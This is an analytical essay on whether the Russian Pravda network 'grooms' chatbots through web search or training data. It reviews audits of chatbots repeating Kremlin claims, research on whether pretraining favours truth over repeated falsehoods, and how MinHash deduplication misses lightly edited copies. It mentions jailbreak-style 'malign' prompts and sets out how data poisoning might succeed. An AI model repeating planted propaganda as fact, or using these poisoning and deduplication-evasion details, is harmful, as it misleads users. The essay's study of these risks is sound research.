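Viginum, the French government agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the Pravda network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat. The best-known case against it is *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NewsGuard counted about 150 Pravda sites aimed at 49 countries. Some 40 of them publish in Russian under names such as News-Kiev.ru, and about 70 target European countries, including in languages with as few speakers as Irish. An IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea runs the network. The sites republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers, and produce no original articles. According to a later NewsGuard report, *Claude’s Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl,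 Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026), the network had grown to nearly 300 active sites and 6.3 million articles a year by 2025.

Hardly anyone reads these articles. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's 67 Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded in February 2025 that the network was probably writing for machines, and that the larger a set of pro-Russian narratives is, the more likely a model is to absorb it. In January 2025, John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a conference there that "we can actually change worldwide AI" by pushing Russian narratives.

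This is weak evidence of intent and even weaker evidence of success. A website without readers may simply be a failure, and Russian campaigns have been known to exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets. At the same event, Dougan complained that no good models existed for amplifying Russian news because developers had trained all the existing ones on Western media, which would mean that grooming had not yet worked.

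The word "grooming" also covers two routes, search and training data. NewsGuard writes that the network infiltrates the "retrieved data" of chatbots, which means search, but elsewhere in the same report describes it saturating training data. The two routes need different remedies. *TildeOpen LLM* reports removing the network's sites from the model's training data and cites NewsGuard's audit among the reasons, although the audit tested finished chatbots, most of which cite web pages.

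The Pravda network's content has at least a plausible path into training data. In March 2025, DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* described links to Pravda sites on Wikipedia, which many developers use for training. However, a Wikipedia footnote contains only an article's address and perhaps its headline. Searching a public training corpus for Pravda text, as Waight and colleagues did for Chinese state media, would provide better evidence.

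### What the 33% measured

NewsGuard's audit used 15 false claims that the network had spread between April 2022 and February 2025. One was that the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had banned Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network. NewsGuard put each claim to ten chatbots in three ways. It asked about the claim neutrally in an "innocent" prompt, asked for details as if the claim were true in a "leading" prompt, and tried to get the chatbot to write disinformation in a "malign" prompt, in some cases with instructions for getting round the chatbot's safeguards. This produced 45 answers from each chatbot and 450 in all.

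The company's analysts found that the chatbots repeated the false claim in 33.55% of answers, refuted it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in 18.22%. Six of the ten chatbots repeated the claim as fact when asked "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?"

A third of NewsGuard's prompts asked for disinformation outright. A chatbot that complies is following a harmful instruction, so its answer is weak evidence of what it would tell someone who wanted to know the truth. NewsGuard also counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated the false claim with only a caveat urging caution. The report gives no separate rates for the three kinds of prompt, so readers cannot work out how often the chatbots misled an ordinary user.

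The headline also overstates the connection with the Pravda network. The chatbots linked to false Pravda stories in 56 of the 450 answers. Roughly 151 answers repeated the false claim, so at least 95 of them did so without such a link. Some of those may have come from the two chatbots that cite no sources. In others, the chatbots may have drawn on the Russian outlets that Pravda copies, or simply accepted the premise of a leading question.

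When chatbots do include links, the dates of the linked articles suggest that they came from search. One chatbot reported that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Trump, citing a Pravda article of 20 February 2025. NewsGuard published the audit two weeks later. Developers usually need months to train and release a model, so the article is very unlikely to have been in the training data.

### Data voids

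A data void is a topic with so little reliable coverage that a search returns mostly unreliable pages. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues borrowed the idea from research on search engines and tested it against the grooming theory in April 2025. They put 13 questions to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 from Manchester and Bern, four times in each city, which gave 416 answers. Five of the questions came from NewsGuard. Three others were about widely debunked claims, such as the claim that NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine. The remaining five were about details found only in Pravda stories, such as the claim that the Pentagon supervises 13 biological weapons laboratories in Armenia.

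The chatbots supported a false claim in 21 answers, or 5%, and linked to Pravda sites in 34, or 8%. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. In the other 30, the chatbots usually warned that the claim was unverified or connected it with disinformation, but ten presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

Alyukov and colleagues reason that successful grooming would put Pravda links in answers of all kinds. None of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims had one, compared with 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions and 20 of the 160 about obscure details. They conclude that chatbots cite Pravda when a search finds nothing better. If so, a user would be misled only after asking a very specific question about a poorly covered topic, and only if the chatbot's safeguards also failed.

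The pattern rests on fewer than 416 separate observations. The researchers asked each chatbot each question eight times, and all 34 links came from five of the 52 question-chatbot pairs, four with Copilot and one with Grok-2. Because these two chatbots mostly behaved the same way each time a question was repeated, the 34 links are closer to five observations than to 34.

Links are also evidence about retrieval only. A model that learned Pravda's text in training could repeat it without citing anything. Gemini produced 14 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim, yet it never linked to a Pravda site. It may have used other pages, learned the claims in training or guessed. Alyukov and colleagues concede that they cannot fully rule out hallucination, though they found no made-up web addresses, a common sign of it.

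People can also create data voids deliberately. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, describes how Russian operations spread a story with distinctive terms across fringe sites until a search for those terms returns little else. An invented event also creates a void, because credible reporters have no reason to cover it. Alyukov and colleagues counter that Pravda does not seem to target voids, because it copies whatever pro-Kremlin sources publish, whether or not Western media have covered it. But Pravda still fills voids by copying indiscriminately.

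For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index, a nonprofit that studies disinformation, asked two models whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Only Russian state-aligned sites carried the story. One answer from Mistral Large stated that Russia had taken the village and cited the Russian defence ministry, with no further caution. Claude Sonnet 5 attributed the report to Russian state media and added that it had found no independent confirmation. Mistral's answers over eight attempts ranged from reporting no evidence to stating the capture as settled fact, so they are poor evidence that the model holds a belief about it.

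If missing coverage is the main problem, the number of copies matters less than it would in training, because a single page can mislead a chatbot when nothing contradicts it. More copies still make it likelier that one reaches the chatbot. If a search engine or filter has a 0.1 probability of missing each site, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of 11 sites gets past it is 1 − 0.9¹¹, or 0.69. Real filters are better than this at catching sites with related addresses. Still, NewsGuard found 11 Pravda sites spreading the claim that 450 Ukrainians a month were drowning in the Tisza river while fleeing the draft, and Claude repeated it with a link to one of them. Whether several copies in the prompt also make a model trust the claim more is a separate question.

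Marc Faddoul, director of the research organisation AI Forensics, told Marchl and colleagues that articles exposing Pravda often link to it, and that search engines may rank its sites higher because of those links.

### The language of the question

Evidence from Latvia fits neither explanation neatly. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers about the 2026 Latvian parliamentary election from Claude, Gemini, OpenAI's search and Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. The three researchers work at a research centre in Riga that NATO accredits but does not command. They found that 34.6% of answers in Russian cited sources that hostile states own or influence, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. Only 1% of these citations were to the Pravda network, and most were to openly Russian state media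 and institutions.

The network that is supposed to have flooded the search results hardly appears in them, which counts against the grooming theory, at least for search. The rate also did not rise before the election, though one might expect it to if a campaign were driving it. But hostile sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, and the data-void account would predict the opposite for citations. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues blame the way the assistants choose sources in Russian. They found a similar pattern in the Swedish election of 2026, where the rate for Russian answers was 20.9%, and they think Latvia's Russian-language media made the problem worse in Latvia.

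Even without a chatbot, search engines return more pro-Kremlin propaganda in Russian than in English or Hindi. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, sent queries about 20 pro-Kremlin narratives to Google, Bing, Yandex and DuckDuckGo in January 2024. Trained coders read 2,183 of the returned pages and judged whether each supported the narrative. Overall, 18% did, and the rate was 36% for Russian, 20% for English and 8% for Hindi. About half the pages came from queries already worded like the propaganda, so these rates are not typical of searches in general.

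Tonneau and colleagues also found that a list of known propaganda sites missed most of the pages that supported the narrative, because many were on ordinary news sites. About a fifth of the pages from news outlets supported it. A count of citations to hostile outlets therefore misses propaganda that reaches a chatbot through a respectable source, and it includes accurate pages from those outlets.

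The Latvian figures need to be read with this in mind. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues describe the answers as generally factual, though the assistants rarely told readers that a source was tied to a state. A voter who asks in Russian what Moscow said about the election may reasonably get a link to the Russian foreign ministry. Data voids could still explain false answers, even if they don't explain the citations. An answer on a well-covered topic may be accurate despite drawing on Russian state media, because they are one source among many, but in a data void they are the only source.

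Openly using such sources is a separate problem in the European Union, which has sanctioned several of the outlets. Researchers report that Google's Gemini and other chatbots have cited one of them (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU sanctioned outlet*). Euronews reports that Reporters Without Borders also found chatbots serving content from sanctioned state outlets (*AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds*, 2026).

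### Why the rates run from under 10% to 70%

The largest audit suggests that the risk is small. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) summarises a study the pair published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in December 2026. Their software generated 6,000 questions, some from documented Kremlin propaganda and some from ordinary news about Ukraine, and collected nearly 90,000 answers from five leading models. Fewer than 10% of the answers to questions about Kremlin narratives agreed with those narratives, and the rate was lower for questions from ordinary news. More than half of the answers that presented the Kremlin's perspective also cast doubt on it.

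GDI found far higher rates. Claude repeated the contested or false claim it was asked about in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral did so in 71% of its 128.

Greene and Shapiro think earlier audits overstated the problem mainly because they were too small. Some were tiny, such as Re:Baltica's *Experiment* (2025), which put four questions to each of five chatbots. Another auditor reports in the Kyiv Independent that Alice, the assistant from the Russian company Yandex, endorsed propaganda in 86% of its Russian answers, or six out of seven. Marchl and colleagues report that Claude repeated pro-Kremlin claims in 15% of answers to typical users' prompts, or three out of 20. If the answers were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 36%.

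NewsGuard's larger audit is also less precise than it looks. If its 450 answers were independent, the standard error of the 33.55% would be √(0.3355 × 0.6645 / 450), or about 2.2 percentage points. If instead every chatbot responded to a given claim in the same way whatever the prompt, there would be only 15 independent observations, and the standard error would be about 12 points. The true standard error is somewhere between the two.

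But a small sample makes an estimate noisier without pushing it up or down, so sample size can't explain why so many of the small audits gave high rates. The choice of questions probably explains it. GDI picked topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream media barely mention. NewsGuard picked claims it knew the Pravda network had spread. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, published an audit of 300 questions in October 2025. It found that four chatbots cited Russian state-attributed sources in just over 10% of answers to neutral questions and nearly a quarter of answers to malicious ones. If ISD had asked only malicious questions, its headline figure would have been nearly a quarter instead of about 18%.

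The low and high figures can therefore both be right. Suppose a chatbot repeats false claims in 70% of answers on data voids and 3% of other answers. If a tenth of the questions concern data voids, the overall rate is 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 3%, or 9.7%. Nobody outside the companies knows how often real users ask about such topics.

The choice of claims to test can also make chatbots look better than they are. Auditors often take false claims from fact-checkers, whose articles the chatbot can then find. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) used a model to reword 100 such claims so that the search would be less likely to lead straight back to the original fact-check.

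The definition of "repeat" matters about as much. GDI counted any answer that stated the claim, even if the model then flagged or contradicted it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% and presented it as true in 28%. For Mistral, the figures were 20% and 48%. Answers that presented the claim as true made up about 20% of all 128 answers for Claude and 34% for Mistral.

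The think tank Demos reported a similar spread in a study of 3,000 answers about claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outfit under EU sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), five models supported or amplified the claims in about one in six answers, used them without mentioning their origin in another 31%, and refuted them in 52%.

| Audit | Narrower count | Broader count |
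|---|---|---|
| GDI, Claude | Presented as true: 20% | Repeated in any form: 70% |
| GDI, Mistral | Presented as true: 34% | Repeated in any form: 71% |
| Demos, five models | Supported or amplified: about 17% | Also used without naming the origin: about 48% |
| NewsGuard, March 2025, ten chatbots | Repeated: 34% | Repeated or gave no answer: 52% |

The last row also affects a comparison over time. NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025) reports a 24% failure rate on Pravda claims, counting answers that failed to address the claim. Counted the same way, the March rate was 52%, so the improvement was 28 points, if the two sets of claims were equally hard. Comparing the 24% with the March figure of 33%, which leaves out those answers, would show an improvement of only nine points.

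Citation counts vary just as widely. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington research institute, counts links to "state-aligned" media, a very broad category that covers any outlet that echoes a government's agenda and lacks editorial independence. Such a link may support an accurate sentence. A count of links can also miss pages that shaped the answer, since GDI found that Claude sometimes searched the web without producing any citations.

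Products differ in how and when they search, which adds to the variation between audit results. Alyukov and colleagues let each chatbot decide whether to search, as an ordinary user would, but they also asked for a list of sources with links, which probably encouraged searching. Huo (2026), in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines in guarding against foreign propaganda*, describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard using false claims from China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the claims and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse than the chatbots. An audit that includes those summaries may therefore find a higher rate of repeated false claims than one limited to chatbots.

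### What a test without search would add

When a model can search the web, its answers do not show what it learned in training. A model that learned a lot of propaganda in training might still answer well because its search returned good reporting, while one that learned none might repeat a false page it fetched. Audits of recent news show especially little about training, because the claims they test are often newer than the training data. Marchl and colleagues, for example, tested Claude in late April 2026 on claims that had spread since January.

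To separate the two routes, researchers would need to ask the same model the same questions with search on and off, about claims that had circulated for years before its training ended. They would also need false claims in the same style that nobody had published, because a model may agree with a leading question about anything. Suppose a model affirmed 30% of the published claims with search on, 12% with search off, and 10% of the unpublished ones with search off. Search would then account for 18 percentage points and exposure in training for about two.

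Even this would not separate them completely. Training also teaches a model which outlets to distrust, which affects how it treats the pages it retrieves. A low rate with search off may only mean that later training taught the model to reject propaganda it recognises, whatever it absorbed before. With an open model, researchers could compare the probabilities of the true and false answers directly, as Churina and colleagues do.

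One benchmark does test models without search. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models?* reports that the Institute of the Estonian Language gave 60 models 75 questions on 14 Russian propaganda narratives. The questions were in English, Estonian and Russian, had neutral, biased and manipulative wordings, and covered long-standing topics such as the status of Crimea and the history of NATO. A version of Claude Opus 4.5, calibrated against the judgments of disinformation experts, scored each answer from 1 to 5. Claude Fable 5 came first with an overall score of 95.2, and Mistral's models were in the bottom third.

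The best model from 2024 scored 73.1, according to Ars Technica's *These LLMs are the best at resisting Russian propaganda* (2026), and newer models generally did better. If training on Pravda articles were damaging models, scores might have fallen as the network grew. But developers have improved much else since 2024, and those gains could hide a small harmful effect. The judge may also favour answers in the style of its own family of models. And the benchmark rewards pushing back against propaganda, a skill developers can teach after pretraining, so a high score does not show that the weights contain no trace of the repeated text.

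The Estonian institute did not run its questions with search on, so its scores cannot be compared with the audits of chatbots. Neither NewsGuard nor Alyukov and colleagues ran their audits with search off. Greene and Shapiro mention no comparison of results with search on and off in their article or in the abstract of their preprint, *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs* (2026), and Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mention none in their summary. NewsGuard audited Claude before and after it gained web search in March 2025, but tested different claims each time.

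GDI came closest, by leaving search on and giving Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude. These sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 in one condition and 13 in the other. With so few answers, this could be chance. It could also mean that the same claims reached Claude through sites not on the list, or that Claude was following the wording of the question. Finally, Claude could have learned the claims in training, but that is unlikely for stories as recent as the one about Volnoye.

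## The case that training favours accurate text over repeated falsehoods

A model that only matched frequencies would learn whatever its training text repeated most, true or false. Some researchers argue that real models do better, for two reasons. If false statements tend to appear on the same pages, a model can predict a page's text better by tracking whether the page is reliable. Accurate reports of an event also agree with one another while mistaken ones differ, so a model can assign more probability to the true account than to any single error.

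### Whether false statements cluster

Ravfogel and colleagues call the first idea the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than other writers to add that the Earth is flat. If a model recognises the first claim as false, it can raise the probability of the second and so reduce its loss. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) had already proposed that models group writers who share features and use these groups to tell true statements from false ones.

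For evidence, Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of documents, described in *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024), in which annotators had marked whether each mentioned event took place. Of the 71,274 mentions with a definite label, 2.09% were "certain-false". If these were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be certain-false with a probability of 0.0209², or 0.00044. The actual rate was 0.0009, about twice as high. So if one mention in an article is certain-false, the probability that another is also certain-false rises from 2.1% to about 4.3%.

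However, "certain-false" marks an event that the text presents as not having happened, whether or not the text is true. Li and colleagues told their annotators to judge from the text alone. "The minister did not resign" contains a certain-false resignation even if the sentence is true, and an invented massacre reported as fact would be certain-true. Ravfogel and colleagues call the documents news articles, but Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), who assembled the original collection in *MAVEN*, took them from Wikipedia. The count therefore shows that events presented as not having happened cluster in encyclopedia articles. This is hardly evidence for the hypothesis, which remains plausible.

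### How a small model learns to separate true from false

Ravfogel and colleagues make a better case. Their toy model shows how a language model could learn during training to distinguish reliable text from unreliable text, if false statements do cluster. Each training example has a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, nationality of Churchill, British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct; otherwise, both are random.

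Suppose a model has memorised the correct attributes but ignores the first pair. It can give the correct second attribute a probability of only about ρ. If it checks the first pair, it knows which kind of example it is reading. When there are very many possible attributes, this check reduces the loss on the second attribute by

H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ).

The reduction in loss is 0.69 when half the examples are true but only 0.056 when 99% are, so the incentive is weak if falsehoods are rare.

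The researchers then worked out how a one-layer transformer, a minimal version of the usual language model design, does this check. It first memorises which attribute belongs to each subject. When it reaches the second subject, it averages information from the words before it. Training arranges this information so that a subject and its correct attribute partly cancel out, while a mismatched pair does not. The vector, or list of numbers, that represents the text so far therefore has a smaller magnitude after a true pair. The next step rescales every vector to the same magnitude, which enlarges whatever remains after the cancellation, including the prediction of the second attribute, so the model is confident in its memorised answer after a true pair and spreads its probability more widely after a false one.

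In a fuller version with 99% true examples, the model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches of training text, but the separation of true from false appeared only after about 7,500.

Llama 3 8B, a finished model, shows some of the same behaviour. When completing statements about the languages people speak, it gave the correct answer a probability 4.55 times lower after two false sentences than after two true ones. This shows that the model adjusts to how reliable the preceding text seems, but not that it learned less from unreliable pages during training.

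The internal signal is also reliable only for a narrow range of statements. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's vectors whether a statement was correct. The classifiers worked mainly for factual recall, such as which country a city is in, and failed when judging a statement required several steps of counting or arithmetic. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier trained on affirmative sentences got their negations almost exactly backwards, though this stopped in the middle layers. A claim about who provoked a street clash is very different from the statements on which the signal is reliable.

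A deeper difficulty for political text is that the toy model defines the "true" attribute as the one that most often accompanies a subject. In the earlier example of 80 copies against 20 reports, such a model would memorise the false death toll, and a page giving the correct one would look unreliable. The false dispatch would lose this advantage if the sites carrying it contained many other errors that the model could recognise, but state news sites also publish plenty of accurate dates, names and football scores.

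### Learning more from reliable sources

Krasheninnikov et al. (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a source's record of accuracy affects how much a model learns from it. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about those people. Separate sentences matched each string to a person. The match was always right in sentences that began with one tag and always wrong in sentences that began with another.

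The researchers then trained the model on sentences about new people, using both tags but no questions. Afterwards, it answered questions about these people better if the reliable tag had introduced them. Since the tags were meaningless strings, the model must have learned from the earlier examples which one marked reliable text.

This is the most direct evidence that training can reflect more than how often a claim appears, but the differences were small and became noticeable only in models with at least one billion parameters. When the researchers asked a model directly who a string stood for, sentences with a tag the model had never seen worked better than sentences with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why.

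*Physics of Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment in which seven-eighths of the training data was junk. Marking the useful documents with a special token, much like adding "wikipedia.org" to every Wikipedia paragraph, reduced the harm from the junk. But *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of media literacy in models, notes that developers pretrain on documents without such labels, so models have to tell sources apart mainly by superficial style.

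Models may favour official text because of its style. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that when training documents disagree, models learn faster from formal writing with few spelling errors. They attribute this to a general preference for features that indicate agreement with most of the data. A state news script is formal and well edited, and hundreds of sites may carry the same wording. A model that relied on these cues might give the script more weight than an eyewitness account full of spelling mistakes.

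### When errors scatter

Training may favour accurate claims even if the model can't judge its sources, because sources that err independently are more likely to agree on the truth than on any one falsehood. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, simulated 100 experts, each of whom knew only 20% of the facts about an invented world and made independent errors about the rest. The researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, on what these experts wrote. When it always chose the most likely next token (greedy sampling), it answered more than 80% of questions correctly. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model on chess games and found that it sometimes played better than anyone whose games it had learned from.

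Frequency matching alone can produce such results, because a correct answer with a probability of only 0.20 is still the most probable one if the rest of the probability is spread over many wrong answers. When GPT-2 sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed close to that of the experts. A model that matches frequencies in this way is usually right under greedy sampling, but its token probabilities would make it appear badly underconfident.

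The advantage disappears when sources repeat the same error. If the 80 sites carrying a false death toll published eight different figures, ten sites each, the correct figure would have a probability of 0.20 and each false one 0.10. Greedy sampling would then produce the correct figure. If all 80 sites published the same false figure, as in the original example, greedy sampling would produce that figure instead. Abreu and colleagues note that non-experts often share misconceptions, and that a majority vote cannot then be relied on to correct them.

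### Whether the truth gets more than its share

A stronger claim is that training gives accurate text more probability than its frequency warrants. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, an earlier version of the paper discussed in the first section. The training text contained solutions to mathematical problems, half of them correct and half wrong. When the errors were random, the smallest model preferred the correct solution to a wrong one in 83.1% of pairs, and the largest did so in 89.1%.

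These percentages exaggerate the preference, since scattered errors make paired comparisons easy for the correct solution to win. The current version of the paper therefore relies on the aggregate share,

share = p(correct) / [p(correct) + p(wrong 1) + … + p(wrong k)],

where the sum covers every wrong solution that the error rules could have produced. With one correct and one wrong solution per problem, as in the main experiment, a model that matches frequencies has a share of exactly 0.50, however many possible wrong solutions divide the other half between them. A higher share means that the model favours the correct solution beyond its frequency. Like the log-likelihood difference, the share measures belief and not calibration.

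When the errors were random, the model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct solution, nine points above chance. The older measure put the same model 37 points above chance, because it preferred the correct solution in 87.4% of pairs. In the three smaller models, the correct solution's share was between 18.6% and 44.1%. Small models also assign probability to wrong solutions when they have seen only correct ones, so these low shares do not show a preference for errors. In a control without errors, the smallest model assigned only 64.1% to the correct solution, while the largest assigned 99.7%.

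Against one consistent false rule, the correct share stayed between 43.5% and 48.8%, which Krestnikov interprets as no preference. One later experiment with a single false rule was an exception, with correct shares of 55.6% to 63.0%.

Models also favoured correct solutions by more than their frequency predicted when those solutions were in the minority, as long as the errors were random. With four random errors for every correct solution, frequency matching predicts a share of 20% for the correct solution, but the 86-million-parameter model gave it 36.1%. When the errors followed a consistent false rule, models favoured the majority solution. The smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when it made up 60% of the training text, and in 90% when it made up 80%.

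The contrast also appeared in some larger models, though less evenly. Models based on the newer Qwen3 design, with 418 million and 474 million parameters, gave the correct solution 56.8% and 54.9% of the time against random errors. The result for a GPT-2 model of similar size was inconclusive. Against a consistent rule, the share of correct solutions stayed within about two percentage points of 50% in all of these models.

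### The claims that Krestnikov withdrew

The earlier version attributed the preference to compression. Predicting text well is equivalent to compressing it, and one correct rule takes less space to describe than a long list of unrelated errors. On this view, models should favour the truth more strongly as the false alternatives become harder to describe.

The current version of Krestnikov's paper withdraws the claim that a more complicated falsehood steadily strengthens the preference for truth. Krestnikov had supported it by increasing the number of false rules from one to ten. The share of pairs in which the smallest model preferred the correct solution rose from 46.6% to 88.3%, but the correct solution's aggregate share of the probability fell from 47.9% to 38.7%. The extra rules had only divided the false probability into smaller pieces.

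Another control made the false system progressively longer to describe. In the largest model, the correct share was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3% at the four levels, rather than rising as predicted. Krestnikov now treats compression as an interpretation of the difference between random and consistent errors, not as something the experiments measured.

Another explanation is that the model can exploit a falsehood only if it can predict which one will appear. In one test, the wrong answers varied, but a digit in the problem determined which one the text used, and the share of correct answers fell below 50%. Krestnikov cautions that the models may simply have become less sure of the correct answer.

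### From false arithmetic to a political script

A repeated political script resembles the consistent false rule. Every copy gives the same wrong death toll, so a model can learn that figure as easily as the right one. If the result carries over to such scripts, training would not favour the accurate figure, and the number of copies left in the corpus would matter.

Mathematics may be a poor guide, though, because a model can work out an unseen sum from a rule but not the number of people killed in a particular clash. In one of Krestnikov's additional tests, on ordinary prose, a program consistently replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs. The models preferred the original paragraph in only 45.9% to 48.7% of pairs, so they again showed no preference for the truth. The same test with random replacements could not show whether scattered errors lead models to favour the truth in prose, because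 there were too many possible wrong paragraphs for the measure to work.

False political accounts may also conflict with facts elsewhere in the corpus, such as hospital records or the dates of funerals. In Krestnikov's tests of such conflicts, adding observations that contradicted the false rule did not help, apparently because the discrepancies were regular enough for the model to learn them too. Building a check into the problem itself did help. The smallest model then preferred the correct solution in 70.9% of pairs and the largest in 60.5%, though Krestnikov did not measure the aggregate share in this test. Claims in political text may rarely be linked as tightly as the steps of a calculation.

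All these models are tiny by current standards. Krestnikov reports replicating the main result at up to 3.08 billion parameters, but training covered less than half of the text for those models. Larger models store far more information about the world and might detect contradictions that small ones miss. Experiments that plant repeated counterfactual statements in the training text of larger models test more directly whether repetition changes the models' answers.

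### What is true and what sounds true

A model that separates true statements from false ones may only be tracking how plausible they sound. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested this with successive saved versions of OLMo 3 and Apertus, two open model families. They showed each version correctly labelled examples of obviously true claims and of obviously false ones, such as that the Renaissance began in Japan. They then asked it to label surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year, and common misconceptions, such as that frogs are reptiles. A model should label these correctly if it tracks truth and incorrectly if it tracks plausibility.

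The models switched between the two repeatedly during pretraining. Their scores on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable, so general noise does not explain the changes. Larger models followed the truth more often, but they also switched back. Wen and colleagues suggest that deeper and shallower ways of processing text compete for a model's limited capacity, and that the data in each stretch of training may determine which prevails. The test compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" after a set of labelled examples, so it measures which of two answers the model prefers, not how well calibrated it is.

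*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) found a related overlap between validity and plausibility in trained models. The internal directions for "this argument is valid" and "this statement is plausible" had a cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.64, where 1 means the directions are identical. Comparisons with two other concepts gave values between −0.17 and 0.13.

Common misconceptions are repeated falsehoods, so they are the part of Wen and colleagues' test closest to political propaganda. A model may also come to treat an official claim as true if hundreds of sites have carried it for years. This could happen even with a model that can distinguish true from false statements on unfamiliar subjects, and how likely it is could depend on when the developer stopped pretraining.

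## Does deduplication remove repeated political text?

If training gives a consistently repeated falsehood about as much weight as its share of the text, the number of copies left in the corpus matters. Developers routinely deduplicate training text, mainly to save computing time, protect privacy and improve their models, so any effect on propaganda is a by-product. The usual methods work well on long passages that websites have copied word for word, but they miss much of the text that people or programs have partly rewritten, which is common in official political writing. Most experiments on deduplication measure memorisation, so they provide little evidence about whether it changes a model's beliefs or calibration.

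### How the software finds copies

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* describes two methods that many developers have since adopted. One of them, exact substring removal, looks for passages of at least 50 tokens (a few dozen words) that occur more than once. The program joins all the documents into one long string, takes the text from each position to the end of the string, and sorts these stretches of text alphabetically. Stretches that start with the same words end up next to each other, so the program only needs to compare neighbours. When it finds a repeated passage, it deletes the passage from one document and keeps the rest of that document.

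The other method compares whole documents, and so catches pages that differ in small ways throughout. The program breaks each document into overlapping sequences of five words and computes the Jaccard similarity,

J = (sequences found in both documents) / (sequences found in either document).

J is 1 if the two documents contain the same sequences and 0 if they share none.

Computing J for every pair of documents in a large corpus is impractical. C4, a public collection of 360 million English web pages, has about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ pairs. A technique called MinHash instead estimates J from short signatures. A hash function turns each five-word sequence into an effectively random number, and the program records the smallest number in each document. The smallest number across two documents is equally likely to come from any of their distinct sequences. The documents have the same minimum if that sequence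 appears in both, which happens with probability J.

In the version that the paper describes, the signature has 9,000 numbers, which form 450 groups of 20. Two documents are a possible match if all 20 numbers agree in at least one group. The probability of this is

1 − (1 − J²⁰)⁴⁵⁰,

or 0.99 when J is 0.8, 0.30 when J is 0.7 and 0.02 when J is 0.6. The program then checks each possible match by counting the edits that would turn one document into the other. If the number is less than a fifth of the longer document's length, it treats the two as near-duplicates.

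### A wire story and a template

Suppose two newspapers carry the same 400-word agency report, each under its own ten-word headline. The report contains 396 five-word sequences, and each headline adds ten that the other page lacks. J is 396/416, or 0.95, so the program removes one of the pages.

Suppose a foreign ministry publishes accounts of two meetings, each with 20 sentences of 20 words. Every second sentence is stock text that appears in both accounts, and the rest describe the visitor and the subjects discussed. Each stock sentence contains 16 five-word sequences, so the accounts share 160. J is 160/(396 + 396 − 160), or about 0.25, so the program keeps both. Exact substring removal is unlikely to remove the stock sentences either, because no shared passage is longer than 20 words.

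Much lighter editing can also defeat the comparison, because changing one word in the middle of a text alters five sequences.

| Difference between two 400-word texts | J | Probability of a possible match |
|---|---|---|
| Each has its own ten-word headline | 0.95 | Almost 1 |
| 13 scattered words differ | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| One word in ten differs, evenly spaced | 0.33 | Almost 0 |
| Every second sentence differs | 0.25 | Almost 0 |

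If an editor changed 13 words in a dispatch, or about 3% of it, the program would fail to match the edited version with the original more than half the time.

### How much deduplication reduces recitation

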